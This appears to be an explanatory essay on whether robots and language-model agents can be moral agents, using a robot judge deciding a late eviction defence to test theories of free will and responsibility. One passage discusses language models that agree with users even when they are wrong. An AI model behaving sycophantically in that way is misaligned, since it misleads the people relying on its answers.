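# Can a robot be a moral agent? Free will, responsibility and the ethics of robot judges

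## What is a moral agent, and why ask the question about judges?

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for decades about whether an artificial system could also be one. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models, the programs behind chatbots, are not moral agents because they have no commitments of their own behind the text they produce. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a robot with no conscious experience could in principle be a moral agent.

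"Robot" is a broad word in this debate. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, use it interchangeably with "machine" and "computer" and include programs that have no body, so a language model counts. A robot judge, in this sense, is an artificial system whose output settles a legal dispute. Courts already use software in some of their work, so it matters in practice, as well as in philosophy, what a decision-maker must be like before it may decide, for example, whether someone keeps her home.

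### Agents and patients

An agent is something that acts. People and dogs are both agents, as Himma points out in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, whereas a tree grows leaves without performing any act. The usual way to identify an action is by the kind of explanation it needs. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) gives the example of John, who drinks a glass of milk because he fears that he is dehydrating and believes that the milk will help. His fear and belief explain why he drinks. If John blinks because sand has blown into his eye, the sand explains the blink, not his beliefs.

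A moral agent must be able to do more than act, since a dog acts and nobody thinks it wicked. Brey describes a person who finds a wallet, weighs what he would like to do against what he ought to do, judges that he should hand it to the police, and does so because of that judgement. Semler observes that toddlers are agents but not moral agents, because they do not yet have the concept of moral wrongness.

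A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes such a being as mattering for its own sake, so that mistreating it wrongs *it*, beyond any bad effects on others. An infant is a clear case of a patient who is not an agent. Her parents wrong her if they neglect her, but if she pulls a cup of tea off the table and scalds her father, she hurts him without wronging him. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, places simple animals in the same position, because they can feel pain but cannot make choices they could justify.

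Human adults are both moral agents, who can do wrong, and moral patients, who can be wronged. Most philosophers have assumed that any agent is also a patient, but someone might build a robot that reasons well about right and wrong and has no welfare that could be harmed. Behdadi and Munthe therefore treat agency and patiency as separate questions. For a court, the question of agency comes first, because a tenant facing eviction needs to know whether the machine deciding her case can treat her rightly or wrongly, whatever people owe it in return.

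### One term, several meanings

Much of the disagreement about whether robots can be moral agents comes from the term itself. Semler finds that "moral agent" in the literature may mean a being that we expect to meet moral standards, one that has obligations, one that acts competently in moral matters, one that governs itself, or one that deserves praise and blame. A healthy adult usually fits all of these definitions, but a machine might fit only some. For example, it might choose well in hard cases even though it would be absurd for anyone to resent it.

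Behdadi and Munthe trace the debate to two rival conceptions of moral agency. On the standard view, which the philosopher Deborah Johnson defends, an agent must have inner states, such as desires and beliefs, that together form a reason for acting and directly cause what it does. On the functionalist view of Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, a system needs only three outward features: it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an immediate external trigger, and can alter how it does this in response to experience. A program that learns from its users could meet these conditions without meeting Johnson's. Floridi and Sanders accept that such a program may be a source of evil, but they think we should not blame it. Müller notes that some authors use "agent" in a weaker sense, borrowed from software engineering, that does not imply responsibility or rights.

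Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe find this so unhelpful that they propose abandoning the search for conditions for moral agency and asking instead how far people *should* include machines in practices such as assigning responsibility. The proposal has some merit, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because any good answer will have to mention what the machines are like.

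Semler's own definition is demanding, since it requires a moral agent to be able to act *from* moral reasons and to be responsible for doing so. A cashier who counts out the right sum because it would be wrong to cheat the customer acts from honesty, while a cash machine that pays out the same sum only acts in accordance with it. Both customers get their money, so anyone who thinks only the result counts will find the definition too strict. But this is the definition that makes the question about judges worth asking, because nobody doubts that machines can produce outputs that happen to match what morality requires.

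### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor offered a way to describe machines that fall between the cash machine and the cashier.

Ethical impact agents are machines whose operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's simplest example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. A more serious example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for child riders. A machine's impact can also change over time. Moor imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year, which is harmless before 2000 and harmful from then on.

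Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design. Aircraft alarms warn pilots when the ground is too close, and cash machines check the balance before they pay out money. Engineers considered what would be right when they designed these machines, which never consider it themselves. Vices can also be built in, as when a virus makes a computer send spam.

Explicit ethical agents identify the morally relevant features of many different situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's example is a robot that coordinates relief after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and decides whom to help first.

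Full ethical agents do all this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts that are about something. Moor gives normal adult humans as his example.

Moor thought that engineers should aim at explicit ethical agents, and wrote that sophisticated ones existed only in fiction. That part of the essay has aged. Language models now discuss moral dilemmas across a vast range of subjects and supply a justification on request, which is outwardly what Moor asked for. What this amounts to is in dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)

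An overview of the risks of treating AI models as human says that current models lack moral competence in the strong sense, which includes motivation and concern for others, but that how they handle morally relevant information is worth studying. Moor proposed a modest test, in which a robot would be asked to justify its decisions and its answers would be compared with those of good human decision-makers. If the robot did as well as they did, he would credit it with competence in that area. Passing would make the robot an explicit ethical agent, but would not settle whether it could be held responsible, which Semler's definition of a moral agent also requires.

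### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible", like "agent", has several senses. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini, 2013) distinguishes them using the example of a party guest who knocks over a vase and breaks it. The guest is causally responsible, as a dog would be if its tail had done the damage. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adopts a standard test for this sense, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the outcome. Robots easily pass this test, as do storms and faulty sensors.

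Someone is legally liable if the law can make them pay or undergo a penalty. If the guest broke the vase out of malice, a court may order him to compensate the host. Only a legal person can be liable. Companies are legal persons, but Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as one. Legislators could change this without deciding any moral question. For that reason, Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency. Fourie also points out that the law already distinguishes between having a legal status and being able to use it. Children, for example, hold rights but generally cannot make contracts.

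Blameworthiness concerns whether someone deserves resentment, indignation or reproach. A person can clearly cause something without being blameworthy for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion but is probably not to blame for it.

To be answerable is to be open to the demand "why did you do that?" and able to meet it with reasons of one's own. Philosophers use the word differently, and some do not distinguish answerability from blameworthiness. A case that Tognazzini takes from the philosopher Gary Watson shows why the distinction is useful. A vicious criminal was abused as a child. His cruelty expresses what he values, so it makes sense to demand that he answer for it. Yet what he went through inclines us to pity him, and we may doubt that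 he deserves full blame.

In many countries, a losing party cannot sue a judge for deciding wrongly, and an honest mistake in a hard case attracts little blame, but the judge must still explain the decision. Pointing out that judges are rarely punished would therefore be a poor defence of replacing them with a machine, because punishment was never the main way they answered for their rulings.

### The conditions usually proposed

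What would a robot need in order to be a moral agent in the demanding sense? The literature that Behdadi and Munthe review, together with Semler's analysis, yields a fairly stable list:

- free will, meaning the capacity to choose between alternatives and control the resulting action
- independence, so that what the agent does originates with the agent and not with whoever designed or raised it
- rationality, which involves having beliefs and goals, weighing them, and acting on the result
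- moral competence, which Semler divides into having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding why an act is right or wrong
- phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent
- fitness for praise and blame, so that holding the agent responsible has a point

Few writers insist on every item, and the items are not independent of one another. Himma, for instance, defines a moral agent as one that can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. Consciousness is not part of this definition, but Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require it. A philosopher who explains understanding differently can accept the same definition and reach the opposite conclusion about machines.

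### A late defence

Suppose a landlord asks a court to evict a tenant, and the tenant files her defence two days after the deadline because she was in hospital. Under the rules, the landlord's claim now counts as undefended, and she will lose her home. But the judge is allowed to extend the deadline.

This small case involves most of what judges do. The judge has to find the facts, including whether the tenant was in hospital, on which days, and whether she could have asked someone else to file for her. The judge then has to apply a rule, which here means little more than counting days. The judge also has discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. The hospital stay is a reason to grant an extension. The landlord's interest in a prompt decision is a reason to refuse one, and so perhaps is fairness to other tenants who met their deadlines despite difficulties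 of their own. Finally, the judge gives reasons for the decision, so that the losing side can see why it lost and a higher court can check the ruling.

The judge also holds an office, which confers authority and brings duties such as impartiality. A law student might study the same papers and write a better decision, but it would bind nobody. Porter and colleagues would say that a machine in that office could have tasks but no duties, since on their account only legal persons and moral agents have duties.

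A court could use a machine in this case to different degrees. At the least, software assists the judge by calculating the deadline, finding the hospital's letter in the file and gathering earlier rulings on late defences, and the judge decides. The court delegates more when the machine recommends an outcome, such as refusing the extension, perhaps with draft reasons, and the judge approves or changes the draft. It delegates the most when the machine makes a binding decision on whether the tenant may defend the claim. The machine is a robot judge only in this last case. It remains one even if the tenant can appeal to a human, because its decision stands if nobody appeals.

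The borders are less firm in practice than on paper. A judge who approves a hundred recommendations in a morning without opening the files has decided those cases in name only. People tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it. This habit, known as automation bias, can make a recommendation almost binding without any change in the law.

When software only assists a human judge, the judge can supply whatever moral agency the case demands, and the software needs none. When the machine's decision is binding, no human is there to supply it at the moment of judgement. The late defence therefore raises the question of which conditions of moral agency must be met by whoever decides the case. Counting the days seems to require none. Deciding whether illness excuses the delay may require moral understanding, and telling the tenant why she must leave may require answerability. It is much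 less obvious that either task requires free will or consciousness.

A machine's competence would not settle the matter by itself either. Moor remarks that even if a robot were perfectly able to choose a person's next meal, she would still, with good reason, prefer to choose it herself. An eviction is different because the tenant would never make that decision herself, but she may still have a claim about what kind of being makes it.

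## Can a system that runs on a program have free will?

A common objection to robot judges is that a machine only does what its program determines. We suppose that a human judge who refuses to extend a tenant's deadline could have extended it, but a program's code and the papers in the file allow only one result. On this view, a program cannot have free will, and so cannot meet one of the usual conditions for moral agency.

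Part of the objection is that someone else wrote the program, but how being designed by others affects responsibility is a separate question. The rest of the objection is about determinism, which may be just as much of a problem for a human judge.

### Determinism and the human judge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism roughly as the view that, given how things stand at one moment, the laws of nature fix everything that happens from then on. Determinism is different from predictability, though people often confuse the two. A deterministic system may be impossible to predict in practice, because tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones later. Determinism also differs from fate, the idea that certain events will happen no matter what we do. If determinism is true, the judge's weighing of the evidence is still one of the causes of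 the ruling.

Physics has not settled whether the world is deterministic. Quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) explains, and it is unclear whether chance at the smallest scale cancels out at the scale of people. If the world is deterministic, a human judge's decisions are just as determined as a program's.

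The philosopher Peter van Inwagen turned this worry into the Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. We have no say over what the laws are or what happened before we were born. Therefore, if determinism is true, we have no say over our acts. The argument doesn't depend on whether the agent has neurons or microchips, so anyone who uses it to deny that robots have free will has to explain why it doesn't also rule out free will in people.

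Compatibilists reject the argument and hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Early compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes held that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of Luke, who fears open spaces so much that he cannot choose to go outside. He would go out if he chose to, but he is plainly not free to.

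Many later compatibilists therefore look at how an action comes about. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require the process behind it to be responsive to reasons. The process must be able to take in reasons, including moral ones, and in at least one possible situation, a good reason to act differently must lead it to produce a different action. Luke's phobia fails this test because no reason would get him outdoors. A script that rejects every late filing also fails, since no hospital letter could change its output. A program that reads the letter and can grant an extension because of it at least reacts to reasons, though this doesn't show whether it understands them. Morgan Porter goes further in *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), concluding that systems able to reason about themselves can have degrees of free will.

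Libertarians (in the non-political sense) hold that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Some think a free agent's reasons cause the choice without guaranteeing it. Others think the agent must cause the choice directly, in addition to any influence the reasons have.

If a robot lacked only indeterminism, engineers could supply it. Chatbots already pick their words partly at random, with some words more likely than others, and engineers could draw that randomness from a physical source. But it is hard to see how this would give the robot more control. Critics of libertarianism raise the same difficulty about people, arguing that if two judges with exactly the same thoughts could rule in opposite ways, the difference looks like luck. Libertarians often reply that the agent exercises control in the act of choosing. Those who believe that agents have a special power to cause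 choices can deny that robots have it, but they then need to explain why brains have it and computers do not.

In *Free Will, Causality and the Self* (2016), the Norwegian philosopher Atle Ottesen Søvik presents a libertarian theory that would be easier for a robot to satisfy. The theory is meant to preserve the conviction that the future can be up to us while avoiding the problem of luck. Søvik argues that free will in the strong sense requires indeterminism somewhere in the world, but not necessarily in the brain. If that is right, a robot would not need a random element in its processor either. A deterministic program in an indeterministic world would be in the same position as a deterministic brain, and its freedom would depend on whether it met the theory's other requirements for agency.

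Free-will sceptics think that nobody has free will. PhilPapers' *Free will skepticism* describes a common argument that determinism rules out free will and that indeterminism does too, because it makes action a matter of chance. Galen Strawson's argument applies whether or not determinism is true. He argues that how you act depends on how you are mentally. To be ultimately responsible for the act, you must be responsible for being that way, so you must have chosen to be that way for reasons. But then you must also have chosen to be moved by those reasons, and so on without end. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, concludes that "nothing can be truly morally responsible". A sceptic of this kind must deny free will to human judges as well as robot judges.

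The objection that a machine only does what its program determines applies to robots but not to people only if people have some freedom from determinism that computers cannot have.

### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List proposes to use one checklist for people, animals and machines. On his account, a being has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires
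- alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take
- causal control: those beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does

List points out that courts already draw such distinctions. They treat a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, and a competent adult differently from someone acting under a compulsion. They do not ask whether the accused could have broken the laws of nature or chosen his own character, because by that standard nobody would be responsible for anything.

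List adapts an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to decide whether something is an intentional agent. We take the "intentional stance" towards a thing when we explain or predict its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and goals, and the "physical stance" when we appeal only to physical causes. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict from the intentional stance.

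List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as agency itself. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but it isn't the ability to drive. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and List thinks we can believe in a system's agency for the same reason.

The condition of alternative possibilities is more controversial, because some compatibilists think free will doesn't require it. Harry Frankfurt invented a type of case to support this view. In one version, a surgeon has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones votes for Clinton on his own, and the device never intervenes. He seems responsible for his vote although he could not have voted otherwise. Dennett drew a similar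 lesson from Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List replies that Luther could have recanted but was unwilling to betray his values.

List also argues that we cannot explain something as an agent without assuming that it has options. When a political scientist explains a vote, she assumes that the voter could choose between several parties, and that he evaluated them in light of what he wanted and chose accordingly. "Why" questions about actions also usually imply a contrast. The tenant, for example, wants to know why the court refused the extension *rather than* granting it.

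This is a good argument about explanation, but it shows that the options are real only if we also accept List's premise that successful explanations are a guide to what exists. Someone who thinks talk of agents is a convenient fiction will say that the options are part of the fiction.

For causal control, List asks whether a mental state is a "difference-making cause" of the action. Two statements must be true:

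1. If the agent had not had that mental state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had that mental state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" explains the action because he would have kept his arm down without it, and with it he would have raised his arm even if the meeting had been slightly different. The exact state of his brain is a worse explanation because it includes many details that make no difference to whether the arm goes up. The intention still exists in the brain, but the action varies with the intention rather than with the brain's exact state. The corresponding question for a machine is whether its goals and representations of the world ever explain what it does better than its underlying algorithm does.

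### How a deterministic program could have options

List's conditions seem to bring back the original objection, because he requires alternative possibilities and the state of a deterministic program allows only one next step.

List argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose that a program has read the tenant's file and has not yet decided. Many different hardware states could underlie this stage. Suppose that one of them, *m1*, leads to an extension and another, *m2*, leads to a refusal. Someone who knows that the hardware is in *m1* can deduce that an extension will follow. But a description of the program as an agent includes only what it represents and what it aims at. That description is the same in both cases and leaves either ruling possible. A system can therefore be deterministic at the level of the hardware and indeterministic at the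 level of the agent. List says the same of people, whose brain states are much more finely detailed than their beliefs and intentions.

Defenders of the Consequence Argument will probably object that the hardware is in *m1*, and that the second option appears only because we have left this out. List replies that free will is a feature of agents, so the relevant possibilities are those that appear when we describe something as an agent. The two sides disagree about what "could have done otherwise" means. If it means that something else could have happened with every physical detail held fixed, no deterministic system has options. But some robots may have options if it means that the agent's situation, described in terms of beliefs and goals, left several actions open.

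Another difficulty is that *m1* and *m2* might differ only in the number that a computer uses to start its random choices. Whether the tenant keeps the home would then depend on a number that is no reason for either ruling. This is the problem of luck again, at the level of the agent, and alternative possibilities alone cannot solve it. The requirement of causal control helps, because the program did not control the outcome in List's sense if the starting number explains the ruling and the program's assessment of the hospital stay does not.

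On List's account, a free choice can be predictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant, but the choice is still his. A judge who always extends the deadline for people in hospital is also predictable, because others understand her reason for doing so.

He also considers the objection that many AI systems do nothing until a person prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that we should see such machines as partners in a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time. The objection has little force against robot judges, because human judges also wait for someone to bring them a case.

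### Three machines and one late defence

To see how the conditions would apply to the tenant who filed two days late because she was in hospital, we can imagine three systems that a court might use.

The simplest system is a script that compares the filing date with the deadline and rejects any defence filed late. We could say that the script "believes" the defence is late and "wants" to enforce the rules, but this adds nothing to the explanation that one date is later than the other. List says the same of describing a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold. The script is not an intentional agent, so the question of whether it has options and control does not arise, even though its programmer could have written a different rule.

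The next system is a statistical risk score. It takes facts such as the tenant's income and past arrears, weights each one based on earlier cases, and estimates a 70% chance that she will fall behind with the rent again. The score is an estimate about the world, so it is a little like a belief. But the system has no goal that would lead it to grant or refuse the extension, and the data and the weights completely explain the score. If the court automatically refuses extensions to anyone who scores above 60%, the score has serious consequences, but the combined system is still a calculation followed by a fixed rule. Making the calculation more complicated would not by itself change this. A storm is too complicated for anyone to follow every molecule, and we still do not explain storms by their goals. List would attribute free will to a system only if explaining it as an agent were clearly better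 than explaining it without agency.

The third system is a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task. Suppose the court has told it to decide applications fairly within the rules. It reads the file, finds the hospital's letter, checks the dates, looks up earlier rulings, compares the effects of granting and refusing an extension, and grants one. The most useful explanation of this decision is that the agent concluded that the tenant was in hospital when the deadline passed and treated this as a good excuse. This explanation attributes to the agent a goal and something like a belief, and assumes that refusal was an option.

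One way to test for control is to run the agent again on altered copies of the file. If the letter is removed and the agent still grants the extension, its apparent belief about the hospital stay made no difference to the decision. If the letter stays but the tenant's name or the order of the documents changes, the agent should still grant the extension. If changing the name changes the result, then the name, or something the model associates with it, influenced the decision. These tests are indirect, because they change the input, while List's two statements are about internal states. But they show that control is partly an empirical matter, and that an agent might have it in one kind of case and lack it in another.

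The language-model agent is therefore the only one of the three with a serious claim to free will in List's sense. A fluent explanation of its ruling is not enough to establish that claim, because a program might produce the same explanation whatever caused the ruling.

### Martela's "functional free will"

List mainly sets out a framework and does not try to settle whether any existing AI has free will. The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela makes the bolder claim that language-model agents already do. His examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Such agents combine a language model with memory and with components for planning and acting, so they can set themselves goals, break them into steps and adjust their tactics. According to the abstract of Martela's 2025 paper, included in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free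 Will?*, the only workable way to explain the behaviour of either agent is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

Martela calls this "functional free will". He distinguishes it from "physical free will", in which intentions would alter the chain of physical causes. He does not claim that the agents have physical free will or are conscious. Martela says in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that we need to assume the latest AI agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

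List agrees with much of this but objects to dividing free will into two kinds. The label "functional" may suggest a lesser version of the real thing. On his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, in people as well as in machines, so there is no physical kind that a robot could lack.

Martela's examples also offer limited evidence. Spitenik is a fictional drone that behaves however its description says, so it cannot provide independent evidence that real drones need this sort of explanation. Voyager is a real system, but an explanation that works for how it plays Minecraft may not work for how another agent rules on evictions.

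### Are the conditions too cheap?

A chess computer considers the legal moves, evaluates them and picks the best. That sounds like choosing between options in pursuit of a goal, but it would be surprising if every chess program had free will. List avoids this result by pointing out that we can also describe the computer as a mechanism that turns each position on the board into the next. Since that explanation works just as well, we don't need to treat the computer as an agent. He admits in a footnote that this argument may not fully succeed, because if we can state the mechanism only by mentioning the program's objective, the explanation still relies on the idea of choosing.

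The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted the conclusion that List wants to avoid. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a process with two parts. One part works out the available actions and their likely consequences, and the other selects the action whose consequences the agent prefers. With two actions, *a1* and *a2*, in a situation *s*, the rule is:

*Choose a1 if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s); otherwise choose a2.*

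In McCarthy's example, greedy John can choose between an action that leads to $2 million and one that leads to $1 million. He prefers more money to less, so the rule determines that he will choose the first. His choice is deterministic, but he reaches it by considering an action he does not take.

Chess programs meet this standard. McCarthy suspected that frogs do not, because they react to a fly without comparing the results of catching it and leaving it alone. He also compared two programs for noughts and crosses that make exactly the same moves. The program that considers the possible moves and their results has free will in McCarthy's sense, while the one that looks up each position in a table of answers does not.

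List and McCarthy therefore disagree about chess computers, which suggests that "free will" in this debate covers more than one ability. McCarthy's version deliberately requires little, since he wanted to start with the simplest case and thought that praise and blame required more. But his comparison of the two programs exposes a weakness in List's approach. If we credit a system with agency because other explanations are infeasible in practice, whether it counts as an agent seems to depend partly on how much we can work out. A robot might then lose its free will when engineers found a better way to explain it. List can reply that the engineers would have discovered that it never had any. That reply works only if there are facts about the system's internal organisation that the engineers could get right or wrong, such as whether it considers options or looks up answers, which is the distinction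 McCarthy draws.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects instead that List's conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue given ends flexibly without human intervention. It holds that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. The article also charges List with treating high-level descriptions as summaries that cause nothing, which is hard to reconcile with his paper, where high-level states cause actions. But the objection about goals is serious. A court's agent may weigh the hospital stay carefully and still be unable to question the aim it was given, such as clearing cases quickly. List would presumably say that this makes its freedom narrower, since he allows agency, options and control to come in degrees.

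### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Sometimes we can explain a language model's behaviour equally well with or without the intentional stance. *Tools, agents, and sycophantic things*, an essay on an online forum, discusses models that agree with users even when the users are wrong. We might say that such a model recognises what the user thinks and wants to please her, or that its training rewarded answers that people liked. The first explanation could still be true if the second is. List notes that we can describe a computer's circuits accurately and still be right to say that the computer is running a word processor. But when both explanations predict the same behaviour, the usefulness of talking about a model's beliefs is weak evidence that it has any.

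The lack of stable beliefs would be more damaging. A language model may answer the same question differently for different users or when the question is reworded. Critics have called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce text that fits the statistical patterns of their training data without having anything like beliefs. If the agent accepts illness as an excuse for a late filing in one run and rejects it in the next, we cannot explain its ruling by its beliefs about illness.

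List replies, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that training a model to predict text does not prevent it from forming beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world might help it predict. True beliefs about the route help a person work out how to get from Prague to Toronto, and they might also help a model complete a text about the journey. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had internal representations of places and dates that stayed robust when the prompt was reworded.

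These findings make it reasonable to think that models can represent facts. They do not show that a model has a settled view about when illness excuses delay, which is closer to the commitments that Keshet thinks language models lack. Levinstein and Herrmann think whether such states exist is largely an empirical question, and a court would need an answer for the particular system and kind of case.

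### Free will is not enough for responsibility

An agent that passes every test and has free will in List's sense still might not be responsible for its rulings. List treats free will as a descriptive question about how we explain what something does, and responsibility as a normative one. He thinks great apes plausibly have goals, options and control over their actions, but we do not hold them morally responsible because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

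Martela agrees that free will is only one of the conditions for responsibility. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible. In the drone's case, Martela thinks the developer is mainly responsible.

For List, then, free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. An agent could be free to grant or refuse the tenant's extension and still not understand why it would matter morally if she lost her home.

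## Does being designed by others rule out responsibility?

Suppose the court's language-model agent meets List's conditions for free will and also understands right and wrong. It extends the tenant's deadline because it cares more about fairness than speed. But it cares about fairness because a company trained it to. If the company had preferred speed, the agent would have refused the extension and defended the refusal just as sincerely. Perhaps an agent cannot be responsible for acting on values that someone else chose for it, however capable it is.

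### Present capacities and past history

Some philosophers think the origin of an agent's values doesn't affect whether it is responsible. Harry Frankfurt holds that people are responsible for what they do to the extent that they identify with the desires that move them, whatever caused those desires. A judge who wants to be lenient, and on reflection wants this desire to guide her rulings, meets that condition. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) calls such accounts nonhistorical, because they make responsibility depend only on what the agent is like when it acts. Historical accounts add that the agent must not have acquired its values or capacities in the wrong way.

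The philosopher Alfred Mele defends a historical account with a story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has considered over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. "Autonomous" here means self-governing, which is more than engineers mean when they call a car autonomous. Since the two are now psychologically alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in how Beth came to have her values.

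Mele's condition concerns "pro-attitudes", such as values and preferences. An agent does not hold a pro-attitude authentically if it is compelled, which roughly means that her psychology leaves her unable to get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and that she did not arrange this herself. The last requirement matters because people sometimes make themselves worse. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) recounts another of Mele's examples, in which Chuck freely trained himself to torture animals without misgivings and now kills people for pleasure. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists implanted Chuck's values in her overnight, and she kills a neighbour the next day. Many people would blame Chuck and excuse Sally.

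### The zygote argument and the four-case argument

Unlike Beth and Sally, who had values of their own before anyone interfered with them, a robot has no values before its makers start work. It is more like a person whose life someone planned from the beginning. Two well-known arguments against compatibilism use examples of such people.

In Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote that she knows will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie is no puppet. In Mele's description, which Fischer quotes in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he deliberates well, controls himself and has no relevant compelled attitudes. The argument runs:

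1. Ernie lacks free will and bears no moral responsibility for any of his acts, because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe.
2. If determinism is true, the origin of an ordinary human zygote does not differ from the origin of Ernie's in any way that matters to freedom or responsibility.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

The first premise rests on intuition. To assess the second, we can compare Ernie with Bernie, a character in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* who is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. The past and the laws of nature determined Bernie's life just as fully, although nobody planned it. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, rejects the second premise. One possible difference between the two is that Diana designed Ernie to act as she wished in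 his circumstances. Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, objects that the conclusion does not follow, because the premises show at most that determinism and a lack of freedom go together, not that determinism is the reason for the lack of freedom.

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument includes a step meant to supply that reason. Professor Plum selfishly decides to kill White in four versions of a story:

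- Case 1: neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to lead to the killing.
- Case 2: neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly in many situations, including this one.
- Case 3: Plum grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies.
- Case 4: Plum has the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world without manipulators.

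Pereboom's first premise is that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, even though he responds to reasons and his act fits his higher-order desires. His second is that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility. For example, it makes no difference whether the neuroscientists did their work seconds or decades before the killing. It follows that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom then argues that the best explanation for all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If so, nobody is responsible in a deterministic world.

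A robot judge is most like Plum in Case 2. But the argument applies equally to Case 2 and Case 4, so anyone who uses it to excuse the robot must also excuse human judges if determinism is true. To deny responsibility only to robots, we need a relevant difference between design and ordinary human development.

### Hakli and Mäkelä's argument against robots

Hakli and Mäkelä try to supply one in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They notice that whenever a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, engineers reply that the next generation will have it. So they grant robots every capacity for the sake of argument, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on values. They object to how the robot acquired these capacities. They think engineering a character is closer to what the dean did to Beth than to how people normally develop.

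A robot has no earlier values for its makers to override, but Mele had already considered this kind of case. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values in place that she cannot shed. The devil bypassed none of her capacities for self-control, because she had none at the time, yet Mele regards the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä apply the idea to robots as follows:

1. A robot needs some built-in goal to do anything at all, including learning.
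2. Its makers install this goal, and the robot cannot shed it.
3. The goal is therefore compelled, so the robot does not hold it authentically.
4. The robot's responsibility for any action rooted in that goal is therefore undermined.

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) adds that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible as members of a team with humans either.

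### Genes, learning and changes of heart

The usual reply is that people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Unless we are willing to excuse everyone, this defeats the simple claim that nobody can be responsible for acting on values she did not choose. It does not refute Mele's zygote argument or Pereboom's argument, because both rest on the premise that ordinary people in a deterministic world are in the same position as designed ones.

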